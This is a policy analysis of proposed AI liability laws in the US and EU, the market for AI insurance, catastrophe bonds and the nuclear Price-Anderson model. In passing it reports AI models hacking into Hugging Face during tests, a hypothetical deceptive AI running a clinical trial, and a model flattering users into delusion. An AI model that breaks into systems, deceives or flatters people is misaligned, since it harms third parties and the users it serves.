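The main proposals for AI liability laws are more conventional than Robin Hanson's formula or Gabriel Weil's punitive damages, and most would make familiar kinds of lawsuit easier to win. The strictest is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. One Senate bill, the RISE Act, would instead protect some developers from lawsuits. Congress has not passed any of the federal bills.

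| Proposal | Status | Who would pay | For what | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Developers, and sometimes businesses that use AI | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, and more | Negligence, a broken promise about the product, or strict liability for a dangerous defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, October 2026 | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by agents | For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards; for operators, knowledge of the risk |
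| ARCH Act | Model state bill | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophes, such as 100 deaths | Strict liability |
| RISE Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Licensed professionals, in place of developers | Mistakes in professional work with AI | Immunity for developers that publish details of their models |

Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the ARCH Act would cap damages or make developers carry insurance.

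### Treating AI as a product

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsor the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide, whereas the Florida court in the Character.AI case ruled only on parts of a single app. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, victims could sue in federal court, individually or as a class, and so could the US attorney general and state attorneys general.

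According to Lanphear, a lawyer at the firm Reed Smith, the bill would let plaintiffs sue on four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. An express warranty is a specific promise about a product. A developer would breach one if it advertised that its agent never spends money without approval, and the agent then emptied a customer's account without asking.

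The bill would remove two of the obstacles Hugging Face would face if it sued OpenAI over the July 2026 breach. It applies to anyone who designs a system for their own use, as OpenAI did with the research model it kept in-house. It also counts financial injury as harm, so the economic loss rule should matter less. Hugging Face would still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

The bill applies to any lawsuit that begins after it becomes law, even if the harm came earlier, and gives victims four years to sue after they discover the harm and its cause. If Congress passed it in 2027, a victim of the 2026 breach might be able to sue. Developers could fairly complain that nobody had warned them, but a developer that thinks the bill might pass already has some reason to be careful.

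A system that broke a safety regulation would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to prevent. A developer could cite its compliance with every regulation as evidence, but a jury could still find a defect. Lanphear considers the rule biased against developers. She also doubts a provision that lets courts infer a defect when the harm is of a kind that ordinarily results from one. She argues that this works for an exploding bottle, but that what an AI model ordinarily does depends on its training, its safeguards and what the user typed. But the provision would help victims who cannot see the developer's internal records.

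A business that uses an AI system would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the business could owe everything the developer would have owed. For example, if a clinic's AI assistant gave a patient dangerous advice that caused $5 million in damages, and the developer had gone bankrupt, the patient could collect from the clinic. The clinic could then claim the money from the developer, but it would probably recover little.

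This is one answer to the judgment-proof problem. It protects victims and gives businesses a reason to avoid developers that might not survive a large lawsuit, or to insist that those developers buy insurance. It would not help people harmed by a model that the developer runs only for itself, because no other business would be involved.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill's supporters include groups for parents and child safety, the youth-founded AI policy group Encode AI, and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Lanphear thinks Congress is unlikely to pass it as written. Product liability has traditionally been left to the states, and a filibuster blocked a proposed national law about forty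 years ago.

The idea has some Republican support beyond Hawley. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, which has similar liability rules. Plaintiffs who challenge a product's design often have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft adds an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". This would help plaintiffs suing frontier developers, since they can hardly build a safer frontier model as evidence.

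The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion to the ARCH Act, would have individual states treat frontier models as products. Its evidence rules may be its most useful part. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of a model's behavior for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case. Courts would also consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, so an emergency shutdown that nobody could use in time would not protect the developer from liability.

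### The European Union's product law

Europe is ahead of Congress, with a revised EU Product Liability Directive that explicitly covers software and AI and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people must prove that a defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the product broke safety rules, the court presumes a defect, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. Lanphear considers the AI LEAD Act more aggressive because it would not give developers that chance.

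The directive is narrower than the American bill in other ways. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault led to the AI output that did the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business that suffers financial loss from someone else's AI agent therefore still depends on its own country's negligence law.

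### Hacking by AI agents

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, and Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which now covers only intentional break-ins.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the liability standards in a US Senate bill on AI agents. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator, whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also prosecute attempts and conspiracies.

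OpenAI was testing its models on hacking problems when the models broke into Hugging Face, so it could hardly argue that it did not know what they could do. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is essentially a negligence question, and it would be as hard to answer under this bill as in an ordinary lawsuit. The bill would mainly help victims of purely financial harm, whose negligence claims might fail under the economic loss rule.

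Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. Two days before announcing the bill, Hawley had described a somewhat higher standard than the bill's. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The difference matters because Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison can deter managers even when damages cannot, because it does not depend on how much money the company has. But managers who could go to jail for an honest misjudgment might avoid testing for hacking ability so that they could later say they had no reason to know about it. The phrase "should have known" is meant to prevent this, though a jury would have to decide what testing it required.

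Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that criminal law has a role, but its rules on intent were written with people in mind. He praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations, and suggested that victims could sue under state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission could enforce its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. He also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which the Hawley-Murphy bill would not do.

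Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to address the same kind of harm through lawsuits by the victims instead. On October 7 she released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would clarify developers' liability for harm their AI agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. Hugging Face was such a third party because it had no part in OpenAI's test.

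Congresswoman Lori Trahan proposes liability in addition to regulation. A few months earlier, she had worked on a bipartisan draft that would require outside audits and incident reports, according to her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The ARCH Act would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless, or persuade a judge that the old rule for activities such as blasting also covers AI. The developer also could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

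The act covers only catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months.

A developer can reach the threshold through deaths and injuries from one event or from all its models combined over twelve months. A company whose chatbots gave medical advice that killed ten people a month would reach it in the tenth month.

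The act would make only frontier developers liable, meaning companies that have used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a training run and that control a model capable of harm on this scale. Hospitals, banks, cloud providers and ordinary users would be exempt, though victims could still sue them under other laws. The Future of Life Institute reasons that business customers have little ability to test a frontier model or make it safe. The exemption is almost the opposite of the AI LEAD Act's rule for bankrupt developers.

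Under joint liability, if several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them. Suppose one company trains a model, a second makes it much better at hacking, and the model then causes $2 billion in damage. If the second company is bankrupt, the first would have to pay the whole $2 billion, even if a court thinks it was responsible for only a quarter of the harm. Developers would therefore have a reason to check whether their partners were careful and could pay their share of any damages.

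Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and change the model. Under the act, a developer that did so would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe the model caused within five years of its release, even if someone else had modified it. If criminals stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model in the third year and used it to shut down a city's water supply, the original developer would probably have to pay, because people have removed safeguards from open models often enough to make this foreseeable.

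The developer could not recall the model or watch how people used it, and free downloads would bring in no money to cover the risk. Some companies would probably stop releasing the weights of their best models. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, because they think these models strengthen defenses and make AI more transparent. The text also leaves some doubt about what happens after five years, since the general rule of strict liability has no such time limit.

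An indemnity clause is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A developer might refuse to supply a hospital chain unless the chain agreed to repay any damages the developer owed. The act would void such clauses, along with terms of service that limit liability or force victims into arbitration. Otherwise a developer with enough bargaining power could pass the cost of a disaster to customers who could have done little to prevent it.

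But the ban seems broader than its drafters could have intended. It voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" the developer, which is what a liability insurer promises to do. Read literally, the act would make insurance against AI catastrophes unenforceable, and victims could collect only from the developer's own assets. The companion bill avoids this problem by voiding only promises from companies that helped develop, distribute or use the model. A state that adopts the ARCH Act should copy that wording.

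The thresholds are a more basic weakness. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed 100 people, but if it killed 99 and did no other harm, their families would have to rely on existing law and probably prove negligence or a defect. The act would also not cover most of the accidents that Hanson and Weil regard as warnings. In Weil's example of a deceptive AI system running a clinical trial, a few hundred people become ill, fewer than the 500 the act requires. The Hugging Face breach would not qualify either, unless a court considered the site critical infrastructure.

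If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that killed 100 people would cost about $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay. They could not pay for one that killed 100,000 people, which would cost $1 trillion. The act would do the most good for disasters that cost between those two amounts. It would do little to make developers pay for the risk of larger disasters because it includes no extra damages for near misses.

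### Protecting developers from lawsuits

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, wrote the RISE Act for AI tools that licensed professionals use, such as a program that helps a doctor read scans. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, a developer would get immunity only if it published key design specifications and a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and where it fails. The act would also override state laws on liability for using these tools.

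Suppose a radiologist uses an AI program that misses a tumor. Under Lummis's RISE Act, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient could sue the developer, and the court would normally drop the radiologist's clinic from that claim if the developer could pay. The RISE Act's approach makes sense if a doctor who has read the model card can catch the program's mistakes. It makes less sense for systems that outperform the doctor, because only the developer can then improve the result.

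The RISE Act would not have protected OpenAI from liability to Hugging Face, since no licensed professional was involved. It therefore offers frontier developers little help with the largest risks. They might gain more from a federal law that overrides state law generally. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. How much the bill protected developers would depend on whether it overrode ordinary tort law as well as statutes written for AI.

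### The administration and the companies

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says AI companies have asked for much broader protection. In a CNBC interview in September 2026, he complained that the labs warned of a 10 percent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield". He refused the request, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). The figure resembles an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at no more than 10 percent.

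In public, however, the companies have asked for government safety rules. Pringle reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on labs to slow down and wanted the government to help coordinate safety standards globally and make them legally binding. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for government guardrails. As Pringle describes their remarks, neither man asked for an exemption from liability. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wants federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", and did not mention liability.

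Bessent may have meant that regulation can protect companies from liability. If the government set safety standards, a company that met them could tell a jury that it had done what the government asked. How much that would help depends on the statute. The AI LEAD Act would treat compliance only as evidence, while the RISE Act would grant immunity in exchange for disclosure.

Bessent also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". But he and David Sacks would rely on existing law, not a new liability statute. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Denying the companies a liability shield has little effect in cases where current law would not make them pay.

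On September 29, AI executives signed a White House document accepting that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding". Ten days later, the administration's AI task force demanded immediate incident reports and warned that it would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, Eastland reports. Neither document created a right to compensation, so a victim could not easily sue over either.

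In Congress, Hawley is at odds with much of his party. At the September 30 hearing, Republicans such as Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. Hawley has found Democratic partners for each of his liability bills, but he will also need Republican votes and does not appear to have many.

Few of these politicians want liability to replace regulation. Hawley has also sponsored a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems, and Trahan supports audits. The White House does want courts to do the work of regulators, but under existing law.

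## Can insurers cover frontier AI?

Robin Hanson, Gabriel Weil and Peter McCluskey would all require some AI developers to buy liability insurance, so their proposals depend on insurers being willing to sell it. As of 2026, a few insurers sell policies for ordinary AI mistakes, but the largest of these policies would pay only a small fraction of the damages these writers have in mind.

### What makes a risk insurable

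Insurers can cover house fires because there are millions of houses and few burn in the same week. Insurers also have decades of records for setting prices, and they know the most a house could cost to rebuild. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that the loss should be accidental and that the premium has to be acceptable to both the insurer and the customer.

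Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of an AI mistake that costs $1 million. The insurer expects about 100 claims, or $100 million. If the mistakes are unrelated, there will almost always be fewer than 130 claims, so $130 million is enough to pay them.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. The insurer has to keep that much money available, and the investors who supply it want a return. The table is based on an assumed return of 8 percent a year on everything beyond the expected claims, and it excludes the insurer's other costs.

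| | Unrelated mistakes | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money needed for a bad year | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly return to investors | $2.4 million | $792 million |
| Premium per business | $10,240 | $89,200 |

Few businesses would pay $89,200 a year to avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

### From a chatbot's mistake to a catastrophe

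Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honor it. Leung and colleagues think insurers can cover this kind of mistake, because one company's chatbot usually goes wrong independently of another's and the cost is limited. But the claims are getting larger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), cites a Minnesota solar company that sued Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

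Insurers have little claims history on which to base prices. Leung and colleagues found no published claims record for any of the specialist AI policies. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents, which suggests that insurers are not yet focusing on the most common problems. Seven products are marketed as covering model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Only three are marketed as covering deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem.

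A longer record would not help much if the technology kept changing. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to this year's agents. They suggest that insurers rely on tests of each customer's system instead. If an agent makes a $20,000 mistake once in every 100,000 test tasks, and the customer runs five million tasks a year, the insurer can expect 50 mistakes costing $1 million in all. This method works for common mistakes, but a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance probably would not appear in the tests.

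When a widely used model fails, thousands of businesses can suffer losses at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had started to reinforce some users' delusions. A similar flaw in a model that businesses build on could quickly affect all their applications. Many software companies keep a second provider's model as a backup, which helps during an outage but less when a model keeps running and gives bad answers.

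An insurer can limit what it pays each customer, but 10,000 policies with a $1 million limit each could still cost it $10 billion. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this combined risk.

Mass-casualty disasters are also hard to insure. Only a handful of developers build models that might cause them, so there are few customers to share the cost, and insurers have no record of past disasters of this kind. An insurer could still limit its own losses by selling a developer a policy capped at $50 million, but if the model did $100 billion in damage, the policy would cover only 0.05% of it.

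| | A chatbot's mistake | One model failing for thousands of businesses | Mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate customers | Yes | Yes, but they share one model | No, only a few developers |
| Losses at different times | Usually | No | No |
| A record to set prices from | Short and soon out of date | Sparse | None |
| Limited total loss | Yes | No | No |

### The market in 2026

Most businesses have a general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. Many of these policies do not mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for AI accidents it never considered when it set the premium. The industry calls this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, it made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

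Insurers are now removing cover for AI. Since January 2026, new standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for other policies, including those that cover directors and professional mistakes. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusions insurers have filed. Many businesses may not have noticed, since most have not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

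In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Allen (2026) proposes four government policies to strengthen the AI insurance market. Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI, whereas Hanson and Weil want it to make developers pay for risks they would otherwise ignore.

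Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public documents up to May 2026. That gave 1,430 combinations, and in 461 of them the insurers' position was clear enough to classify:

- 53 percent offered cover;
- 28 percent were silent or ambiguous;
- 20 percent excluded the threat.

These figures probably overstate how much insurers cover, because the survey counted a threat as covered if the insurer advertised that it was, and the contract's terms might differ. The survey also counted products, not dollars, so a policy with a small limit had as much weight as one with a large limit.

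Specialist AI policies have low limits. Armilla, which sells AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, the highest limit that either Leung and colleagues or Trout and colleagues report for such a policy.

AIUC ties its insurance to an audit. The customer's AI agent has to meet AIUC's own standard, which requires safeguards such as filters that check whether the agent's answers have a source. Outside testers also have to confirm that the agent performs well enough, and they repeat the tests every quarter. AIUC has a reason to make the standard strict, because its business is insuring the agents that pass, but it also wants customers, which is a reason to make it easy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is optimistic about this market, but that view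 deserves some caution because three of the report's contributors, including Cristian Trout, work for AIUC.

AIUC's standard sets requirements for businesses that deploy AI agents, but not for the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. If a bank's AI agent gave bad advice, a policy with this exclusion could pay if the bank had loaded the wrong interest rates, but not if the model had invented the rates. To tell the difference, the insurer would need detailed logs and might have to run the same questions through the model without the bank's software.

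Frontier developers can buy other kinds of insurance, but it does not always cover their losses in full. In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay.

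### How far short the market falls

The liability proposals involve sums far above the $50 million limit.

| Amount | Source | Multiple of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Property damage at which the ARCH Act applies | 20 |
| $10 billion | Punitive damages in the power grid example of Weil's method | 200 |
| $65.6 billion | Hanson's formula for $9 million in harm with all eight conditions, if F is 3 | about 1,300 |
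| $100 billion | Upper end of the insurance McCluskey would require | 2,000 |
| $1 trillion | Weil's original threshold for uninsurable harm | 20,000 |

Specialist AI policies offer far less than $10 billion of cover, which Weil says is usually the most that insurance provides. If a legislature required $10 billion of AI cover today, developers probably could not buy it, and the requirement would act as a ban. Weil's gradually rising threshold avoids this problem, but his proposal would have to rely more heavily on punitive damages while the threshold is low.

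Punitive damages are hard to insure. Some states, including California, do not let insurers pay them, because the wrongdoer is supposed to feel the punishment. A law based on Hanson's or Weil's proposal would have to override that rule, or developers could not insure the largest part of what they might owe. Trout and colleagues note that some scholars would instead limit punitive damages to make AI liability easier to insure.

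### Layered cover and reinsurance

A company that needs more cover than one insurer will sell can buy it in layers. One insurer might pay the first $50 million of a loss, a second the next $100 million, and others the rest, up to a total of $1 billion. On a $120 million loss, the first would pay $50 million and the second $70 million. The upper layers cost less per dollar of cover because losses rarely reach them. Trout and colleagues think businesses will be able to buy billions of dollars of AI cover this way by 2030, but only if insurers share data on incidents and agree on common standards. At today's limits, a developer would need 200 insurers, each willing to risk $50 million, to reach $10 billion.

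Insurers can also buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. An insurer that sells a $50 million policy might pass half the risk to a reinsurer in exchange for half the premium. It then has only $25 million at stake, so it can sell twice as many policies with the same capital. Reinsurers can afford this because they also cover hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, which are unlikely to happen in the same year.

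Reinsurance works less well if a widely used model fails, because many insurers may then claim from the same reinsurers at once. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures, has a similar weakness. Cyber insurers pass on about half their premiums to reinsurers, yet worldwide premiums have only just reached $16 billion a year.

### How a catastrophe bond pays

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the insurance industry, such as pension funds. The investors earn high interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

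Suppose an insurer wants $500 million of protection against an AI disaster for three years. Investors buy $500 million of bonds, and a trust invests the money in safe government debt that earns 4 percent. The insurer adds a premium of 6 percent, or $30 million a year, so the investors receive 10 percent, or $50 million a year.

| | No disaster | Disaster at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums the insurer pays | $90 million | $60 million |
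| Interest the investors receive | $150 million | $100 million |
| Principal the investors get back | $500 million | Nothing |
| Payment to the insurer | Nothing | $500 million |

The trust holds the money from the start, so it can pay even if the insurer or the AI developer goes bankrupt. That is an advantage over a court judgment against a firm with few assets. But the bonds are expensive, because $10 billion of cover needs $10 billion in the trust. An ordinary insurer can promise more than it holds, since its customers will not all have accidents at once. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5 percent of the cyber insurance market.

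Leung and colleagues found that nobody had issued a catastrophe bond for AI, which they blame on the lack of an agreed trigger. A hurricane bond can pay when the wind passes a certain speed. An AI bond might pay when a major model goes offline for twelve hours, but customers with a backup might lose little. A model that gave subtly wrong medical advice for six months could do far more damage without going offline.

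The bond could instead pay when total damage passes, say, $10 billion. That would match the losses better, but someone would have to add up the damage and decide how much of it AI had caused. If the trigger depended on court judgments, investors might wait many years to learn whether they would get their money back.

### Would the price show how risky AI is?

Some people hope that trading in these bonds would reveal how large investors think the risk is. A jury using Weil's formula needs an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and investors with money at stake have a reason to estimate it carefully.

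The bond's price would be hard to interpret. In the example, investors receive a $30 million premium. Those who think the disaster has a 2 percent chance per year expect to lose $10 million a year, and those who think the chance is 5 percent expect to lose $25 million. Either group might buy the bond, depending on how much profit it wants for taking the risk. The 6 percent premium is mainly evidence that the buyers think the chance is below 6 percent.

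The premium could also make the risk look larger than it is. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely bring down the stock market. AI companies account for roughly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains since ChatGPT's launch, according to Trout and colleagues, so an AI disaster might well bring the market down. Investors would want a higher premium for bonds that could lose money at the same time as their shares.

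Investors also know much less than developers do about how dangerous a model is. Trout and colleagues point out that someone would still have to do a costly risk assessment before issuing the bond. The price might then mostly reflect that assessment. Differences between prices could be more useful. If two developers issued bonds with the same terms and investors wanted a 6 percent return on one bond and 9 percent on the other, regulators would have good reason to look more closely at the second developer.

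The price would not reflect the risk of human extinction. Investors who think AI may kill everyone have no reason to ask for a higher premium, because if it did, safer investments would be just as worthless to them. The premium could stay at 6 percent even if every investor thought there was also a 10 percent chance of extinction.

### Where private capacity ends

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could, with some strain, pay for a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They treat losses above $50 billion as almost uninsurable in the private market. This rule of thumb refers to what the whole industry could pay, not to a policy that one developer could buy.

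Several past disasters caused losses larger than the insurance industry could pay out. The same report puts US losses at about $150 billion for the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion for COVID-19, in 2026 dollars. The expected harm in Weil's extinction example is $80 billion, so even a premium that covered only that expected harm would be more than the industry could pay out in a disaster.

Private insurers can also reduce cover when people need it most. After September 11, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer get the cover their lenders required, so planes stayed on the ground and major construction projects stopped until governments stepped in. If insurers reacted the same way to a first large AI accident, developers could lose their cover just as lawmakers became more interested in requiring it.

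Larger sums would have to come from other sources. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned jointly by the frontier developers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the cover for the largest disasters. The nuclear industry already combines private insurance, a shared industry fund and a government role.

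## What does nuclear liability law offer as a model?

Most proposals for insuring frontier AI borrow from nuclear power. In the 1950s, nuclear power was also a new technology whose worst accidents no company or insurer could pay for, and Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), write that Congress wanted to make money available for accident victims and to reassure investors who feared enormous lawsuits. The second aim is nearly the opposite of what Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil want from liability, because Congress was trying to get companies to build more reactors.

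### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The owner of each reactor site must buy the largest liability policy on the market, which currently pays up to $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025.

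If an accident does more than $500 million in damage to the public, the owners of all the large reactors in the country split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The industry calls these payments retrospective premiums because owners owe them only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the system, they could raise about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates that, with the surcharge, the shared payments and the site's own insurance policy would total about $16.3 billion.

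The industry owes nothing beyond that cap. Congress has committed to considering further compensation, and since 1988 its stated goal has been "full and prompt compensation" for all valid claims. But the act does not specify a source of funding.

| Damage to the public | Site's own policy | All reactor owners | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
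| $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion ($26 million per reactor) | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion ($166 million per reactor) | $33.7 billion |

Insurers paid $71 million after the worst American nuclear accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Of that, $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. Adjusters gave evacuated families money to live on and repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers later settled a class action over residents' economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

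No accident has ever done enough damage to trigger the shared payments, so although supporters say the system has worked well, nobody knows how smoothly dozens of owners would pay for someone else's disaster. Even if they all paid on time, collecting the full amount would take almost seven years, because the act limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year.

The act also simplifies lawsuits. After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Owners also bear all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident.

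At first the federal government covered $500 million of the $560 million liability cap, and private insurance covered the other $60 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with the payments from reactor owners. The government's obligation for large reactors effectively ended in November 1982, when the 80th one received its license. Governments could likewise insure frontier AI until the industry can insure itself, though there may never be close to 80 frontier developers to share the cost.

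### Trout's proposal for frontier developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), which Trout wrote before he joined AIUC, proposes a similar law for AI. The law would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these events by the cost of the damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure).

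For these events, the developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited, and the developer would have to carry insurance. Suppose an electric utility buys an AI agent from a software company, which built it on a frontier developer's model, and the agent causes a month-long blackout. Victims could sue only the frontier developer. They would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they could not collect more than the cap.

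Exclusive liability makes insurance easier to sell because one accident leads to claims on only one company's policy. An insurer that can afford to lose $50 million on a single accident has to divide that amount among all the customers the victims might sue. If it insures the developer, the software company, the utility and two contractors, it can offer each of them only $10 million. If victims can sue only the developer, the insurer can offer the developer the whole $50 million, and nobody has to pay lawyers to argue over who was at fault.

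Making the developer exclusively liable gives everyone else less reason to be careful. A utility, for example, might give an AI agent more access to its equipment than it should, knowing that its customers cannot sue it over a blackout. Trout thinks developers are usually in the best position to prevent such accidents, especially as models become more autonomous. The developer could also try to recover money from the utility afterward, since exclusive liability generally limits only whom the victims can sue.

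With a cap on liability, insurers know the most they could lose. Trout expects premiums would be prohibitive without one. He also argues that a cap need not weaken deterrence, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. If the cap is well above the developer's wealth and insurance is compulsory, the developer and its insurer together stand to lose more than the developer would alone.

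Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a precaution would halve that chance.

| | Most they could pay | Expected saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured developer worth $50 billion | $50 billion | $25 million |
| Developer and insurer, with a $200 billion cap | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Society as a whole | $1 trillion | $500 million |

If the precaution costs $80 million, the uninsured developer would skip it. With a $200 billion cap, it would be worthwhile for the developer if the insurer lowered the premium enough to reward it. A $300 million precaution would be good for society but not for the developer in either case.

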